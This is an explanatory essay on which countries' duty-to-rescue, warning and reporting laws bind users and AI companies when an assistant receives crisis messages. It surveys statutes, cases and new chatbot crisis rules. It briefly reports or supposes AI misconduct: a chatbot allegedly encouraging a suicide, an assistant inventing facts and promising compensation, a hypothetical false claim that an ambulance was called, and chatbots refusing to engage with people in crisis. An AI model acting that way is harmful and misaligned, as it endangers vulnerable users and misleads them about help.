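# Whose duty-to-rescue norms should a globally deployed AI assistant follow?

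## What a duty to rescue is and who could owe it when an AI assistant is asked for help

A duty to rescue is a legal obligation to help a person in danger. France, Germany and Quebec impose one on everybody, while California, Ireland and Ontario impose no general duty between strangers. In most places with such a duty, calling the emergency services is enough to meet it. Countries also differ on whether someone who learns of a threat must tell others. A bystander is normally subject only to the local rule, but an AI assistant can fall under several at once because the company that trained it, the company that sells it and the person using it may all be in different countries.

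Take a woman from Ontario who is travelling in Marseille. She has a travel app on her phone. A company in Dublin runs the app, and is the deployer: the firm that offers an AI model to users in its own product. The model comes from a developer in San Francisco, which trained it and set its general rules of behaviour. Suppose she types one of these messages:

- Message A says that a man has collapsed on the beach, and asks whether she has to do anything.
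- Message B says that her brother in Montreal has just written to her that he has taken an overdose.
- Message C says that she will kill her former partner in Berlin tonight.

The man on the beach is a few metres from her, while her brother is an ocean away and may never have heard of the app. In message C, the danger comes from her.

### The legal concepts

The law holds someone criminally or civilly liable for an omission, meaning a failure to act, only if they had a duty to act. Omissions can be hard to distinguish from acts. Weinrib (1980), in *The Case for a Duty to Rescue*, compared a driver who does not brake in time and hits a pedestrian with a person who will not throw a rope to someone drowning in a pool. Both failed to do something that would have prevented the injury, but the driver had helped to create the danger, whereas the swimmer was in trouble before the other person arrived.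 Weinrib's test for a true omission is whether the risk existed regardless of the defendant's presence.

Message A is a rope case for everyone concerned, but message C might not be if the assistant had spent weeks feeding the traveller's anger. The companies would then look more like the driver, and a victim's family could sue without relying on any duty to rescue. Real complaints can combine the two theories. In Gavalas v. Google, a wrongful death suit filed in March 2026, a father alleges that the Gemini chatbot encouraged his son to take his own life. *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (Lior, 2026) reports that he also alleges that the account drew 38 flags for sensitive content in five weeks and that Google never restricted it.

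Reformers who want a duty to rescue in common-law countries have usually proposed a duty of easy rescue, which requires help only when it could prevent serious harm at little burden or risk to the helper. The moral version of this duty has wide support. Rulli and Millum (2014), in *Rescuing the duty to rescue*, describe it as a duty that all people have as moral agents, and give the standard example of a passer-by who sees a child drowning in a shallow pond. They also identify two problems with it. The first is how much the helper must sacrifice, since many people think a man should push his expensive sports car in front of a train if that would save a child on the tracks. The second is where the duty stops, since there are overwhelmingly many easy rescues to perform, and this problem is especially acute for an AI company with millions of users.

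The philosopher David Miller argues in *The Nature and Limits of the Duty of Rescue* that the duty arises from a direct physical encounter, so rescuer and victim must normally be close to each other. On his account, nationality makes no difference, so the traveller owes the man in Marseille what she would owe a man on a beach in Ontario. It is much less clear that a company in Dublin has encountered the man, since it has only her description of him.

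Common-law courts recognise a duty to act between people in a special relationship, even where strangers would have none. Weinrib's examples include husband and wife, carrier and passenger, and employer and employee. Knowing about a danger does not create such a relationship. In Harper v. Herman, a Minnesota case in the Open Casebook collection, an inexperienced diver argued that the veteran boat owner hosting him should have warned him about shallow water. The court began from the rule that realising someone needs help does not, by itself, oblige anyone to give it. This rule makes it harder to hold an AI company responsible, since its only connection to the victim may be that it knew about the danger.

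A duty to warn is an obligation to alert a threatened person or the authorities to a danger posed by someone else. American law limits this duty because the harm depends on what a third person chooses to do. The Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, recognises no duty to control another person's conduct without a special relation to that person or to the potential victim. The Kansas case *Estate of Beckner v Jensen* includes this passage, along with examples of special relations such as parent and child, or someone in charge of a person with dangerous propensities. The best-known example is therapist and patient. In message C, the companies have a customer in Marseille but, as far as anyone knows, no tie to the person in Berlin.

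A duty to report is an obligation to tell the authorities about a crime, planned or committed. It overlaps with the duty to warn in message C, but a warning can go to the intended victim instead of the authorities. There is no crime to report in message B, although some laws may still require the traveller to get her brother help. There is also no crime to report in message A if the man has heatstroke.

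Good Samaritan protection shields voluntary helpers from being sued for honest mistakes, but it doesn't require anyone to help. Confusingly, some American statutes that do require people to help are also called Good Samaritan laws. The protection often covers only help given without expectation of payment, so a company that charges for its assistant may not be covered.

Volunteers need legal protection because helping carries legal risks that walking past does not. In *Williams v. State of California* (1983), the Supreme Court of California explained that a person who did not create a peril generally has no duty to help someone in it. But anyone who chooses to help must take due care, and is liable if carelessness increases the risk or if the victim suffers harm by relying on the help. The court discussed an earlier case in which highway patrolmen parked with flashing lights behind two stalled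 cars, called a tow truck and then drove off without warning. Minutes later a passing car sideswiped one of the stalled cars and injured people nearby. The patrolmen had made the motorists feel safer than they were, and had perhaps kept them from getting other help.

An assistant could do the same kind of damage if it answered message B by telling the traveller that an ambulance was on its way when nobody had called one. So the San Francisco developer has a reason to monitor the promises in its model's replies, even in a state with no general duty to rescue.

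### Three questions in one message

In message A, the traveller asks directly what she must do. That depends on the law that applies to her, whatever the app replies. What the assistant should say is a separate question. It can reasonably tell her to phone for an ambulance even if no law obliges her to, and it would be strange to explain the limits of Ontario law while the man lay on the sand. A third question is what the company must do with what it knows. Here it may well have to do nothing, because the traveller is there and has a phone.

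In message C, the traveller's own obligation is simply not to kill anyone. The hard question is whether a company that holds her message has to tell somebody.

The safest response for the company can be bad for the person in danger. *From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support* (2026) argues that chatbots designed to avoid liability by refusing to engage with people in crisis miss a chance to help. Several of its authors worked for Microsoft, which has an interest in how society judges chatbots, but the argument doesn't depend on who wrote it. A refusal might limit what a lawyer can later quote, but it wouldn't help the brother in Montreal.

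It is also unclear what "knows" means, because a model can answer message C in seconds without any employee reading it. Lior thinks the case for a duty is clearest when software flags a conversation and a person then reviews it. She warns that too broad a duty could tempt companies to stop monitoring altogether, since ignorance might free them from it, though she expects courts to reject wilful blindness as an excuse where the evidence of serious harm is clear.

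### Who can owe the duty

The model cannot owe a legal duty. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) reports that current US law does not recognise AI systems as legal persons, and that Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have passed statutes to keep it that way. The essay opposes those bans, arguing that some legal status might one day help to hold autonomous agents to account, but it concludes that today's language models probably should not have personhood. China has reached a similar position. On 7 September 2026, its Supreme People's Court issued guidance that places responsibility on the people and entities that develop, provide or use a system, as Zhao explains in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes*.

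Small cases have already raised the question of whether an AI can be responsible for what it says. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024) describes a Canadian tribunal's ruling for a passenger who had relied on wrong fare information from the airline's chatbot. The airline in effect suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, and the tribunal rejected this. Sixth Tone reported a case in which a Chinese user named Liang caught an assistant inventing a university campus. The assistant replied that it would compensate him if it was wrong and suggested that he sue. He sued, and in January 2026 the Hangzhou Internet Court rejected the claim because an AI cannot make binding commitments and the developer had not authorised this one. Neither ruling treats the AI as a party. But Air Canada was liable for its chatbot's false information, while the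 Chinese developer did not have to honour its model's promise, and it is hard to say which case an assistant's false "I have called an ambulance" would resemble more.

Any legal duty therefore falls on the user, the deployer or the developer. How the two companies would divide it is unsettled. According to *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (2026), US courts in 2025 had largely not resolved whether developers are liable for what their assistants say. The companies may also have different information. The Dublin firm probably has the traveller's name, phone number and hotel booking, while the San Francisco developer may see the text of her message without knowing who wrote it.

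Miller's account of rescues with several possible rescuers fits this arrangement fairly well. He argues that responsibility lies with the whole group until a fair procedure assigns it to individual members. Strangers on a beach have to assign it on the spot, but two companies can do so beforehand in their contract. If they don't, each may assume that the other is dealing with message C.

### What an assistant or a company can do from a distance

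The possible responses form a ladder, from the least intrusive to the most:

1. The assistant gives safety information, such as how to check whether the man on the beach is breathing.
2. It gives the emergency number that works where help must go.
3. It urges the user to call, and keeps urging if she hesitates.
4. An employee reviews the conversation, usually because software has flagged it.
5. The company sends a message to a trusted contact, someone the user has named in advance.
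6. The company makes a referral: it passes information about the user to the police or emergency services.

Steps 1 to 3 give the user information, and she decides what to do with it. From step 4 on, information about her reaches other people, and mistakes become more serious. Lior notes that even trained psychotherapists struggle to predict violence, and that with so many users and so much violent talk online, false alarms would probably be common.

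Many assistants can only write text, and they may tell users so. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026), a study of replies to people with suicidal thoughts, has separate codes for a chatbot saying that it cannot call emergency services, cannot be present and cannot check on the user later. The study also records whether the chatbot gives the limit as a reason to get help from someone else. That seems the right thing to look for, because "I can't call an ambulance, so please call one now" is more useful to the traveller than a bare disclaimer.

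Even the emergency number is simple only in message A. The European Union advises travellers that 112 works in France and everywhere else in the EU. In message B, dialling 112 from Marseille reaches French services, who cannot send an ambulance to Montreal. The European Emergency Number Association's *Calling PSAPs from abroad* (2020) surveys this problem country by country (a PSAP is an emergency call centre). People abroad could reach Danish and Austrian centres by adding a country or area code, but they could not call German or Irish centres directly. Several countries gave the risk of malicious calls as a reason, since they could not trace or sue a caller abroad.

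Call centres can sometimes relay the emergency themselves. Under the procedure in *PSAP Directory* (McBride, Krastev and Maroščikas, 2024), the call-taker puts the caller on hold, looks up the centre in the other country and phones it. By July 2024, 31 centres in 26 countries were using the directory. It might help with message C if the right German centre has joined, but not with message B, because it covers only Europe. For message B, the better advice is probably to get someone in Montreal to dial 911, or to find a direct number for the city's emergency services.

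### The candidate answers

A court will decide the traveller's own duty under whatever law governs her conduct, and company policy can't change that. The choice of norm is open for the assistant's replies and for what the companies do with her messages beyond what the law requires.

The assistant could follow the norms of the user's location. French norms would then govern all three messages, including the two in which the person in danger is somewhere else. Alternatively, it could follow the norms of the place where the person in danger is, which would be Quebec's for message B and Germany's for message C.

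Another answer is that the assistant should follow the norms of the place where the company is based, so that users everywhere get the same treatment. Someone would have to decide whether that place is Dublin, where the deployer is, or San Francisco.

The remaining candidate is a universal minimum, a set of emergency responses that the assistant would give everywhere, whatever local law requires. It might consist of steps 1 to 3 on the ladder, or go as far as a referral when a user names a victim and a time, as the traveller does in message C.

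## What national laws require of anyone who finds a person in danger

A general duty to rescue usually takes up a sentence or two of a country's criminal code, and it binds everybody, including tourists. Kaufman's *Bad Samaritan Laws*, a database kept by a law professor, lists more than 200 laws that oblige people to help someone in peril or to notify the authorities. The duty is less common than that number suggests, because the database includes repealed laws, bills that never passed and laws that only require people to report crimes, and it counts American states separately. Some entries also bind only people who already had a duty to help the victim. Albania's article 97, for instance, punishes a failure to help only where the law or the person's position already required it, so a stranger who walked past someone in danger would probably not break it.

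The table compares twelve laws that bind strangers. The German wording follows the English translation on juris, a German legal database, and the Belgian, Argentine and Algerian wording follows the texts Kaufman reproduces. The Turkish wording follows the translation in Lewik's *Failure in the duty of assistance or notification*.

| Law | Who must be in danger | Is calling for help enough? | Maximum penalty | Must the helper be at the scene? |
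|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, section 323c | Anyone in an accident, common danger or emergency | Yes, if nothing more is necessary and reasonable | 1 year or a fine | Not stated |
| France, article 223-6 | Anyone in peril | Not always | 5 years and €75,000 | Not stated |
| Belgium, article 422bis (old code) | Anyone in serious peril | Yes, on the wording | 1 year and €500; 2 years if the victim is a minor or vulnerable | No |
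| Brazil, article 135 | An abandoned or lost child, an injured or helpless person, anyone in grave and imminent peril | Yes, on the wording | 6 months or a fine; triple if the victim dies | Not stated |
| Argentina, article 108 | A lost or helpless child under 10, anyone injured, disabled or in danger | Yes, on the wording | A fine of 12,500 pesos | Yes |
| Quebec, Charter, section 2 | Anyone whose life is in peril | Yes, on the wording | None, but the victim can claim damages | Not stated |
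| Turkey, article 98 | Anyone unable to care for themselves because of age, illness, injury or another reason | Yes | 1 year or a fine; 3 years if the victim dies | Not stated |
| Algeria, article 182 | Anyone in peril | Yes, on the wording | 5 years and 15,000 dinars | Not stated |
| Vermont | Anyone exposed to grave physical harm | Not stated | A fine of $100 | Not stated |
| Rhode Island | Anyone who is exposed to grave physical harm or has suffered it | Not stated | 6 months and $500 | Yes |
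| Minnesota | Anyone who is exposed to grave physical harm or has suffered it | Yes | A fine of $300 | Yes |
| Wisconsin | A crime victim exposed to bodily harm | Yes | 30 days and $500 | Not stated |

Writers on the duty to rescue often cite Argentina's article 106, which carries two to six years in prison, but that article covers people who endanger someone or abandon a person in their care. The stranger's duty is in article 108, whose fine is worth very little after years of inflation. The Belgian row gives the text that was in force for decades. Belgium adopted a new Penal Code in February 2024, according to Franssen's *Le nouveau Code pénal et la responsabilité pénale des personnes morales*, and a government bill that reached the Belgian Chamber of Representatives (2025) gives 8 April 2026 as the code's starting date.

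### What the statutes ask for

The laws differ on how serious the danger must be. Quebec's Charter of Human Rights and Freedoms requires help only when someone's life is in peril. French law is broader. According to the government guide *What is non-assistance to a person in danger?* from Service-Public, the offence covers imminent danger to a person's physical or moral integrity, and great psychological distress can count. The danger may come from the person who needs help, so ignoring someone who is suicidal can be a crime. A man lying unconscious on a beach fits every definition in the table except Wisconsin's. The differences matter more for someone like a drunk teenager who is cold and frightened but still talking.

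None of these offences punishes a person who honestly failed to notice the danger. In France, the witness must have known about the danger and chosen not to act. Lawyers can dispute how much the witness must have known. In a case decided in June 1999, a doctor's lawyers argued that the lower court had shown only that he knew his patient was in danger, not that he understood how serious the danger was (judgment reproduced by CNAPE, a French child-protection federation, 1999).

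Most of the statutes let people help either in person or by getting help from others. The French article also offers this choice, but the courts have narrowed it. Replying to a 2018 parliamentary question about better protection for volunteers (Brugnera (2018), in *Soins en urgence à des personnes accidentées sur la voie publique*), the Justice Ministry said that, since a ruling of June 2013, a witness must do both if the situation calls for it. Someone who phones for an ambulance and then stands by while an unconscious man chokes could therefore still commit the offence. The ministry added that a court cannot convict people merely because their help was ineffective.

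German law requires people to give whatever help is necessary and can reasonably be expected of them. In 2016 a man collapsed in the lobby of a bank in Essen, and several customers stepped over him to reach the cash machines. He later died. Prosecutors used the security footage to identify the customers, and Maastricht University's *German Amtsgericht on the duty to rescue* reports that the court imposed fines of €2,400 to €3,600. Prosecutors did not charge one customer who had phoned the emergency services.

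No country in the table requires heroism, but the exemptions for danger vary. The French article excuses anyone who could not have helped "without risk" to themselves or others, which on its face covers even small risks. Service-Public gives the example of a driver who sees a woman trapped in her car in a fast-rising river, calls the emergency services and stays on the bank. The driver has committed no offence, since going in would have been dangerous. Germany excuses people who would face "substantial danger" or would have to breach other important duties, so a German bystander may have to accept a minor risk. Quebec excuses anyone with "another valid reason", a phrase the Charter does not define.

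France and Algeria have the heaviest penalties in the table. A French law of August 2018 raised France's maximum to seven years in prison and a €100,000 fine when the victim is a child. The English version of the Service-Public guide lists this maximum for victims under 16, but the Ministère de la Justice (2018) circular on the law uses "mineurs de quinze ans", which in French law means children under 15.

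A victim can also sue in several of these countries. In France the victim can join the criminal case as a civil party and claim damages. To win them, the victim must show that the defendant's inaction made things worse. A conviction doesn't require this, and the lower court in the 1999 case called the defendants' arguments about causation irrelevant to the offence. In 2013 Germany's Federal Court of Justice accepted that a breach of section 323c can support a claim for damages. Criminal law in Canada is a federal matter, so Quebec's duty is civil and depends on victims or their families to sue.

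### The common-law rule and its American exceptions

In England, Ontario and most American states, a stranger has no general duty to help, however easy it would be. Law students usually learn this rule from *Yania v. Bigan*, a 1959 Pennsylvania case. Bigan persuaded Yania, a visitor to the strip mine he ran, to jump into a deep trench full of water, then did nothing while Yania drowned. The state's Supreme Court dismissed the widow's claim. It held that persuading Yania to jump was not a legal wrong, because he was an adult in full possession of his faculties, and that Bigan had no duty to rescue him merely because he saw him drowning.

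The 1928 Massachusetts case *Osterlind v. Hill* is closer to the position of an AI company. A man rented a canoe to a drunk customer. The canoe overturned, and the customer clung to it for about half an hour, shouting for help. The owner heard him but ignored him, and the court found that the owner had no duty to rescue him. Courts today are more willing to find a special relationship between a business and its customer, and might well decide the case differently.

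A special relationship created a duty to rescue in *Horsley v. MacLaren*, a 1971 Supreme Court of Canada case. A guest named Matthews fell off MacLaren's cabin cruiser into the cold water of Lake Ontario. MacLaren reversed towards him when he should have turned the boat and approached bow first. Another guest, Horsley, dived in to help. Both guests died, and Horsley's family sued MacLaren. The court accepted that MacLaren, as host and skipper, had a duty to do his best to rescue Matthews. Someone watching from another boat would have had no such duty. The majority treated MacLaren's mistakes as errors of judgement, not negligence.

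In *Against Samaritan Laws* (2018), Melkevik defends the no-duty rule on classical liberal grounds, as part of a wider objection to forcing people to be altruistic. The economist Walter Block worries about where a duty to rescue would stop, asking in Pew Charitable Trusts' *Why It's Hard to Punish Bad Samaritans* (2017) whether someone who must throw a drowning man a life raft must also feed him if he is starving.

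Real cases make the no-duty-to-rescue rule unpopular. In July 2017 a group of Florida teenagers filmed and mocked 31-year-old Jamel Dunn as he drowned in a pond. Florida had no rescue law that applied to them, and lawmakers there and in Arizona began drafting bills. The law professor David Hyman had described this sequence in 2006 and again in The Volokh Conspiracy's *The Duty To Rescue, or How Kind Are Strangers?* (2009). In his account, the press denounces the bystanders, the prosecutor admits that they can't be charged under criminal law, and politicians introduce legislation.

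Few of these bills become law. Pew Charitable Trusts counted three states with a broad duty to rescue (Minnesota, Rhode Island and Vermont) and three with a broad duty to report crimes (Hawaii, Washington and Wisconsin). Wisconsin's statute combines the two, since a person who knows that a crime is under way and that the victim is at risk can satisfy it by either summoning help or giving it.

Rescue laws differ on whether a person must be at the scene, which matters for AI. Rhode Island's law, as given in UMKC School of Law's *Rhode Island General Laws*, applies to a person "at the scene of an emergency", as does Minnesota's. Vermont's applies to anyone who "knows that another is exposed to grave physical harm". Read literally, that could include someone who learns of an emergency from a screen, though the fine is only $100.

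### Duties to report a planned crime

In message C, the traveller says she will kill her former partner in Berlin. The useful act is to tell somebody, and Germany has a separate offence for failing to do so. Section 138 of its Criminal Code requires anyone with credible information that someone is planning or committing certain serious crimes to tell the authorities or the person under threat, if there is still time to prevent the crime. These crimes include murder, robbery, kidnapping and arson, but not ordinary assault. Deliberate silence carries up to five years in prison, and reckless silence up to one.

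Section 139 exempts clergy from reporting what people tell them as spiritual advisers. Relatives escape punishment if they made earnest efforts to stop the crime, and lawyers, doctors and psychotherapists may keep a confidence on the same condition, but neither group may stay silent about a planned murder. Anyone who prevents the crime by means other than reporting it also escapes punishment. The section has no exception for technology companies or their staff, so if German law applied, an employee who read message C and believed it would have to call the police or warn the former partner.

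In France, Article 434-1 of the Penal Code punishes people who know of a serious crime and do not tell the authorities when it is still possible to prevent or limit its effects or stop the offender from committing more crimes. The maximum penalty is three years in prison and a €45,000 fine. According to an explanatory note to an amendment in the Assemblée nationale, spouses and close family are exempt unless the victim is a minor. Because the article refers to a crime and not a plan, it may not cover a threat until the person who made it starts to carry it out. According to a bill in the Assemblée nationale, Article 434-3 requires anyone who knows of the abuse of a child or vulnerable person to report it, and the basic penalty for not doing so is the same.

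But article 223-6 can fill some of the gap, because it contains two offences, which a judgment of the Cour de cassation (2013), France's highest criminal court, distinguishes. The first paragraph punishes anyone who could have prevented a serious crime, or an offence against someone's bodily integrity, by immediate action and without risk, but did not. The second punishes failure to help a person in peril. Algeria's article 182 has the same two offences. The French guide applies the first paragraph to a passenger who sees a man rubbing himself against a woman on the metro and does not even tell the staff. The Cour de cassation's *Crim. 13 mai 2015, n° 13-83191* (2015) concerns a graver case that was still in the courts almost sixteen years after the events. In August 1999, a man was present at a fatal beating and walked on without calling for help while the victim lay on the ground.

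For message C, a French prosecutor would have to argue that phoning the police was an "immediate action" that could have stopped the killing. That argument seems plausible if somebody read the message in time.

American reporting laws are narrower. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Duty to Rescue/Report Statutes* lists Rhode Island's duty to report a murder, manslaughter, sexual assault or armed robbery. That duty binds only people at the scene who know that someone is a victim, so it would not cover a company that reads about a killing planned for later.

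### People at a distance, and companies

These duties could apply to an AI company only if they apply to people who are not at the scene. Rhode Island's and Minnesota's plainly do not. Argentina's article applies to someone who "finds" the person in need, and Article 450 of the Dutch code punishes someone who *witnesses* another's mortal danger. Both wordings suggest that the person must be present.

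Belgium's article 422bis goes furthest in the other direction, covering both a person who has seen the danger and one who has only heard it described by people asking him to intervene. But it excuses someone who had not seen the danger and had reason to think the appeal was not serious. An AI company could rely heavily on that defence, because many users write fiction, test the system or joke. It could also argue that a user who asks an assistant for advice has not asked the company to intervene. That argument is good for message A, where the traveller only wants to know what she must do, but it would be weaker if a user begged the assistant to send an ambulance.

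The French article does not expressly require presence at the scene, and the official guidance implies that it isn't necessary. According to Service-Public, a lawyer, teacher or psychologist who knows that someone is in danger and stays silent can be guilty of the offence, despite professional secrecy. Such people normally learn of the danger in an office rather than at the scene. The Cour de cassation (2009) also upheld a six-month suspended sentence for a general practitioner on call who had failed to help. Unlike a travel app, though, a doctor on call has promised to be available.

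A company can probably commit the offence under French law. Legifrance's *Code pénal* (2022) provides penalties for companies convicted of offences including murder and causing death by carelessness. Article 121-2 makes a company answerable for what its governing bodies and representatives do on its behalf. A prosecutor would therefore need to find someone with authority in the company who knew of the danger and chose to do nothing. An automated flag that no employee opened would probably not be enough.

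Belgium also punishes companies, and Franssen asks in a subtitle whether the new code's treatment of corporate liability is a regrettable "non-réforme". Companies are harder to punish in some other countries. Germany's criminal law applies only to human beings, though a company can face a regulatory fine for some offences by its managers. Brazil limits corporate criminal liability to environmental crimes, and Argentina limits it to a list of offences such as bribery. Turkey imposes no criminal penalties on companies.

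Quebec may be the most promising place to bring a claim, because its duty to rescue is civil. Its Charter gives the right to assistance to "every human being" but places the duty on "every person", a difference in wording that means the duty could cover companies. However, the Charter requires "physical assistance", which an app in Dublin can provide only by calling someone else to give it.

In several of these countries, an employee who reads a flagged conversation, understands that someone is in danger and does nothing would be at legal risk, but the firm would not. Companies that employ human reviewers should tell them about this risk.

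### Enforcement, and whether the laws change anything

Christopher Roberts, a law professor in Minnesota, told Pew Charitable Trusts that people are rarely, if ever, prosecuted or sued under the American laws. Ken Levy, a law professor who supports the laws, concedes that it is hard to prove a bystander knew about the emergency and could have acted, since the accused can always say he was afraid. European courts do convict people, as the cases from Essen and France show. In 2014, a Danish court sent a woman to prison for a year for leaving another woman stuck in a bog, where she died of exposure.

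Whether the laws make people more helpful is harder to establish. The best-known data come from Hyman, who counted rescues and failures to rescue in the United States between 1994 and 2004. He searched press reports and other sources for failures, and took rescues from the records of the Carnegie Hero Fund, the American Red Cross and about 20 other organisations that give awards for bravery or first aid. University of Illinois News Bureau's *Ordinary heroes abound, expansive study of U.S. rescues shows* gives annual averages of 1.7 failures to rescue, 263 rescues in which the rescuer took a risk, and 1,003 without risk, or about 740 rescues for every failure.

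The ratio shouldn't be taken literally, because failures to rescue are probably undercounted much more than rescues are. Hyman accepts that many failures never come to light. Many rescues go unrecorded too, but the rescuer and the person saved both have reasons to talk about them, while people who walk past get no award and seldom tell a reporter. The study also took place in a country where hardly anyone had a legal duty to rescue. It is good evidence that many Americans help without one, but it can't show how many more would help if they had to.

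Video evidence avoids some of these problems, because a camera also records the people who do nothing. *A golden age of behavioural social psychology?*, a review of bystander research, describes a study of security footage of public aggression in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa, in which bystanders intervened in just over 90% of incidents. Of the three countries, only the Netherlands has a general criminal duty to rescue, so high rates of helping don't depend on one. But the researchers were not testing the law, and a street fight with several onlookers is different from finding a man lying alone on a beach.

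The laws may even do some harm. In *Duties to Rescue and the Anticooperative Effects of Law*, Volokh (1999) objects to dividing bystanders into good and bad Samaritans, and distinguishes at least five types. He worries about witnesses who hesitate at first but might later come forward. If their initial silence was a crime, they have a reason to stay silent. This is a plausible worry about duties to report, but Volokh bases it on an argument about incentives, not on a measured effect.

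Hyman also found that about 100 Americans a year died trying to save someone else, roughly 60 times the number who died because nobody tried. He therefore argued in ATTN:'s *Legal loophole let group teens watch man drown* that a duty to notify professional rescuers is much easier to defend than a duty to step in, since the helper may die too. An assistant that urges a frightened user to phone rescuers first, and not to swim out after a drowning stranger, gives advice that fits nearly every statute in the table and may save the user's life.

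### What the traveller in message A must do

The traveller from Ontario is in Marseille, so French criminal law applies to what she does there, and the lack of a duty at home doesn't protect her. A man has collapsed a few metres away. He is very likely in peril, she knows it, and she can phone for help without risk. If she doesn't call, she could face up to five years in prison and a fine of €75,000, though a first offender would be unlikely to get anything near that. Her message to the app could be used as evidence against her, since it shows that she had noticed him and wondered whether she had to act.

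She should call 112, or 15 for the French ambulance service, and then do what she safely can until help arrives, because the courts may require both. She should stay with him, check whether he is breathing and follow the call-taker's instructions, including giving chest compressions if she can. If other people are already helping, she should at least make sure that one of them has phoned.

A rescuer in France may worry about making things worse. In 2018 the Justice Ministry said that a rescuer who acts calmly and rationally commits no fault, and that France needed no special protection for volunteers. Parliament disagreed, and a law of July 2020 shields volunteers who give first aid from civil liability, except for gross or intentional fault.

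So the correct answer to "do I have to do anything?" is yes. If the assistant told her that strangers owe each other nothing, that would be correct under the law in Ontario, but following the advice in France could make her a criminal. She could hardly count on a French court to excuse her because a chatbot was wrong.

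## Laws that tell chatbot companies what to do in a crisis

Legislators wrote the rescue laws for people who come across an emergency, but since 2025 several governments have adopted or proposed rules for chatbots. The American rules mostly require companies to direct users in crisis to a hotline. An older European Union rule requires some online services to tell the police about suspected threats to life, and a Canadian bill would have a regulator advise chatbot companies on when to do the same. Almost all of these rules apply to foreign companies that have users in the territory.

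| Law | Status | Trigger | What the company must do | Maximum penalty | What brings in a foreign company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | In force since January 2026 | A user expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm | Refer the user to a crisis service | $1,000 per violation, or actual damages if higher | A user in California |
| New York, companion law | In force since November 2025 | A user expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm | Refer the user to a crisis service | $15,000 a day | A user in New York |
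| China, draft of December 2025 | Consultation draft; the final text may differ | A user clearly proposes suicide or self-harm | Have a person take over, and contact a guardian or emergency contact | Orders to correct or suspend the service | A service offered to the public in mainland China |
| Australia, online safety codes | In force for chatbots since March 2026 | A child could reach sexual or self-harm material | Check ages and restrict access | A$49.5 million | A service offered to users in Australia |
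| EU, Digital Services Act, article 18 | In force since February 2024 | Suspicion of a crime that threatens life or safety | Tell the police or judicial authorities | 6% of worldwide turnover | A service offered to users in the EU |
| Canada, Bill C-34 | Before a parliamentary committee | A user expresses suicidal thoughts, or an intention to self-harm or to cause death or serious injury | Interrupt the chat and direct the user to a crisis service staffed by people | C$10 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever is greater | A service that the public in Canada can access |

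### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) regulates "companion chatbots", a term that covers any AI system that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. A general assistant that remembers earlier chats may well qualify, even if its maker sells it for office work. The law exempts bots used only for customer service, business operations or technical assistance, along with some video game characters and smart speakers. The Dublin travel app could probably rely on the customer service exemption if it only helped people with their trips.

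An operator may not let its chatbot talk to users unless the operator has a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm. Under that protocol, the operator must refer users who express suicidal thoughts or self-harm to a crisis service, such as a hotline or text line. This requirement covers users of any age, although the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, a Canadian research group, describes it as a protection for minors. The law does not require the operator to alert anyone else, and a user's threat to kill another person does not trigger the referral requirement.

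Anyone injured by a violation can sue for an injunction, damages and legal fees. From July 2027, companies must also report each year how many crisis referrals they issued, and the state's Office of Suicide Prevention will publish the data. The figure will be hard to interpret, because a company might issue many referrals if its users are in distress, if its filter reacts to song lyrics or if it has a lot of users.

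The law defines an operator as someone who makes a companion chatbot platform available "to a user in the state". A company in Dublin or Beijing is therefore an operator if Californians use its chatbot, while a San Francisco company that served only users abroad would not be. The law is less clear about what an operator owes users elsewhere, because the duty to have a protocol refers simply to "users". A company is likely to build one protocol and apply it to everyone, but a court might hesitate to award damages under California law to a user in Marseille.

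California has since gone further for children. On 10 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025. If a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, its operator will have to alert the child's parents (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*). The operator can be liable if it fails to act. OpenAI supported the law.

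The alert to parents is a bigger step than a hotline number because it gives information about the user to somebody else. It also requires the company to know which users are children and who their parents are. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that operators must either determine every user's age or treat everybody as a minor. The California Legislature's analysis of an earlier version of the bill describes an alert within 12 hours, but only where the child's account was connected to a parent's. Under a limit like that, the company would send no alert about a teenager who opened an account alone, but removing the limit would require companies to identify the parents of a great many strangers.

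New York's law, in force since November 2025, similarly requires operators to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer the user to a crisis service. The state's attorney general enforces it, so an injured user does not have to bring the case. Its definition is narrower than California's because an "AI companion" must be *designed* to simulate a human-like relationship by remembering past conversations, asking unprompted questions about feelings and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, the California Broadband & Video Association opposed a later chatbot bill because it considered California's definition too broad, and recommended New York's instead.

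### China and Australia

In December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules for AI services that imitate human personality and emotional interaction. If a user clearly proposed suicide or self-harm, the provider would have to get a person to take over the conversation and promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. Children and elderly users would have to supply those contacts when they registered.

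This draft requires much more than the American laws do. California's SB 243 and New York's law require companies to give users safety information and a number to call. The Chinese draft requires a person to take over the conversation and the company to contact someone the user knows. It also addresses the problem that a company can't phone a guardian whose number it never collected. Mandatory human takeover would be expensive for a service with millions of users, and regulators often soften such requirements after consultation. A company with users in China should therefore work from the text in force rather than the draft.

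The Australian codes that began covering companion chatbots in March 2026 are mainly meant to keep children away from sexual material and material that encourages self-harm, usually by checking ages. Industry bodies draft the codes, and the eSafety Commissioner, the country's online safety regulator, registers them and can enforce them. The codes may prevent some crises, but they were not written to tell companies how to handle one, and they offer little guidance on what to do when an adult threatens to kill somebody.

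### Article 18 of the Digital Services Act

Of the laws in this group, the EU's comes closest to a duty to report. Article 18 of the Digital Services Act requires providers of hosting services to inform the authorities promptly when they become aware of information that raises a suspicion of a crime "involving a threat to the life or safety" of a person. They must also pass on all the relevant information they have. The duty covers crimes that have happened, are happening or are likely to happen. Unlike section 138 of the German Criminal Code, article 18 is not limited to listed offences and requires only suspicion.

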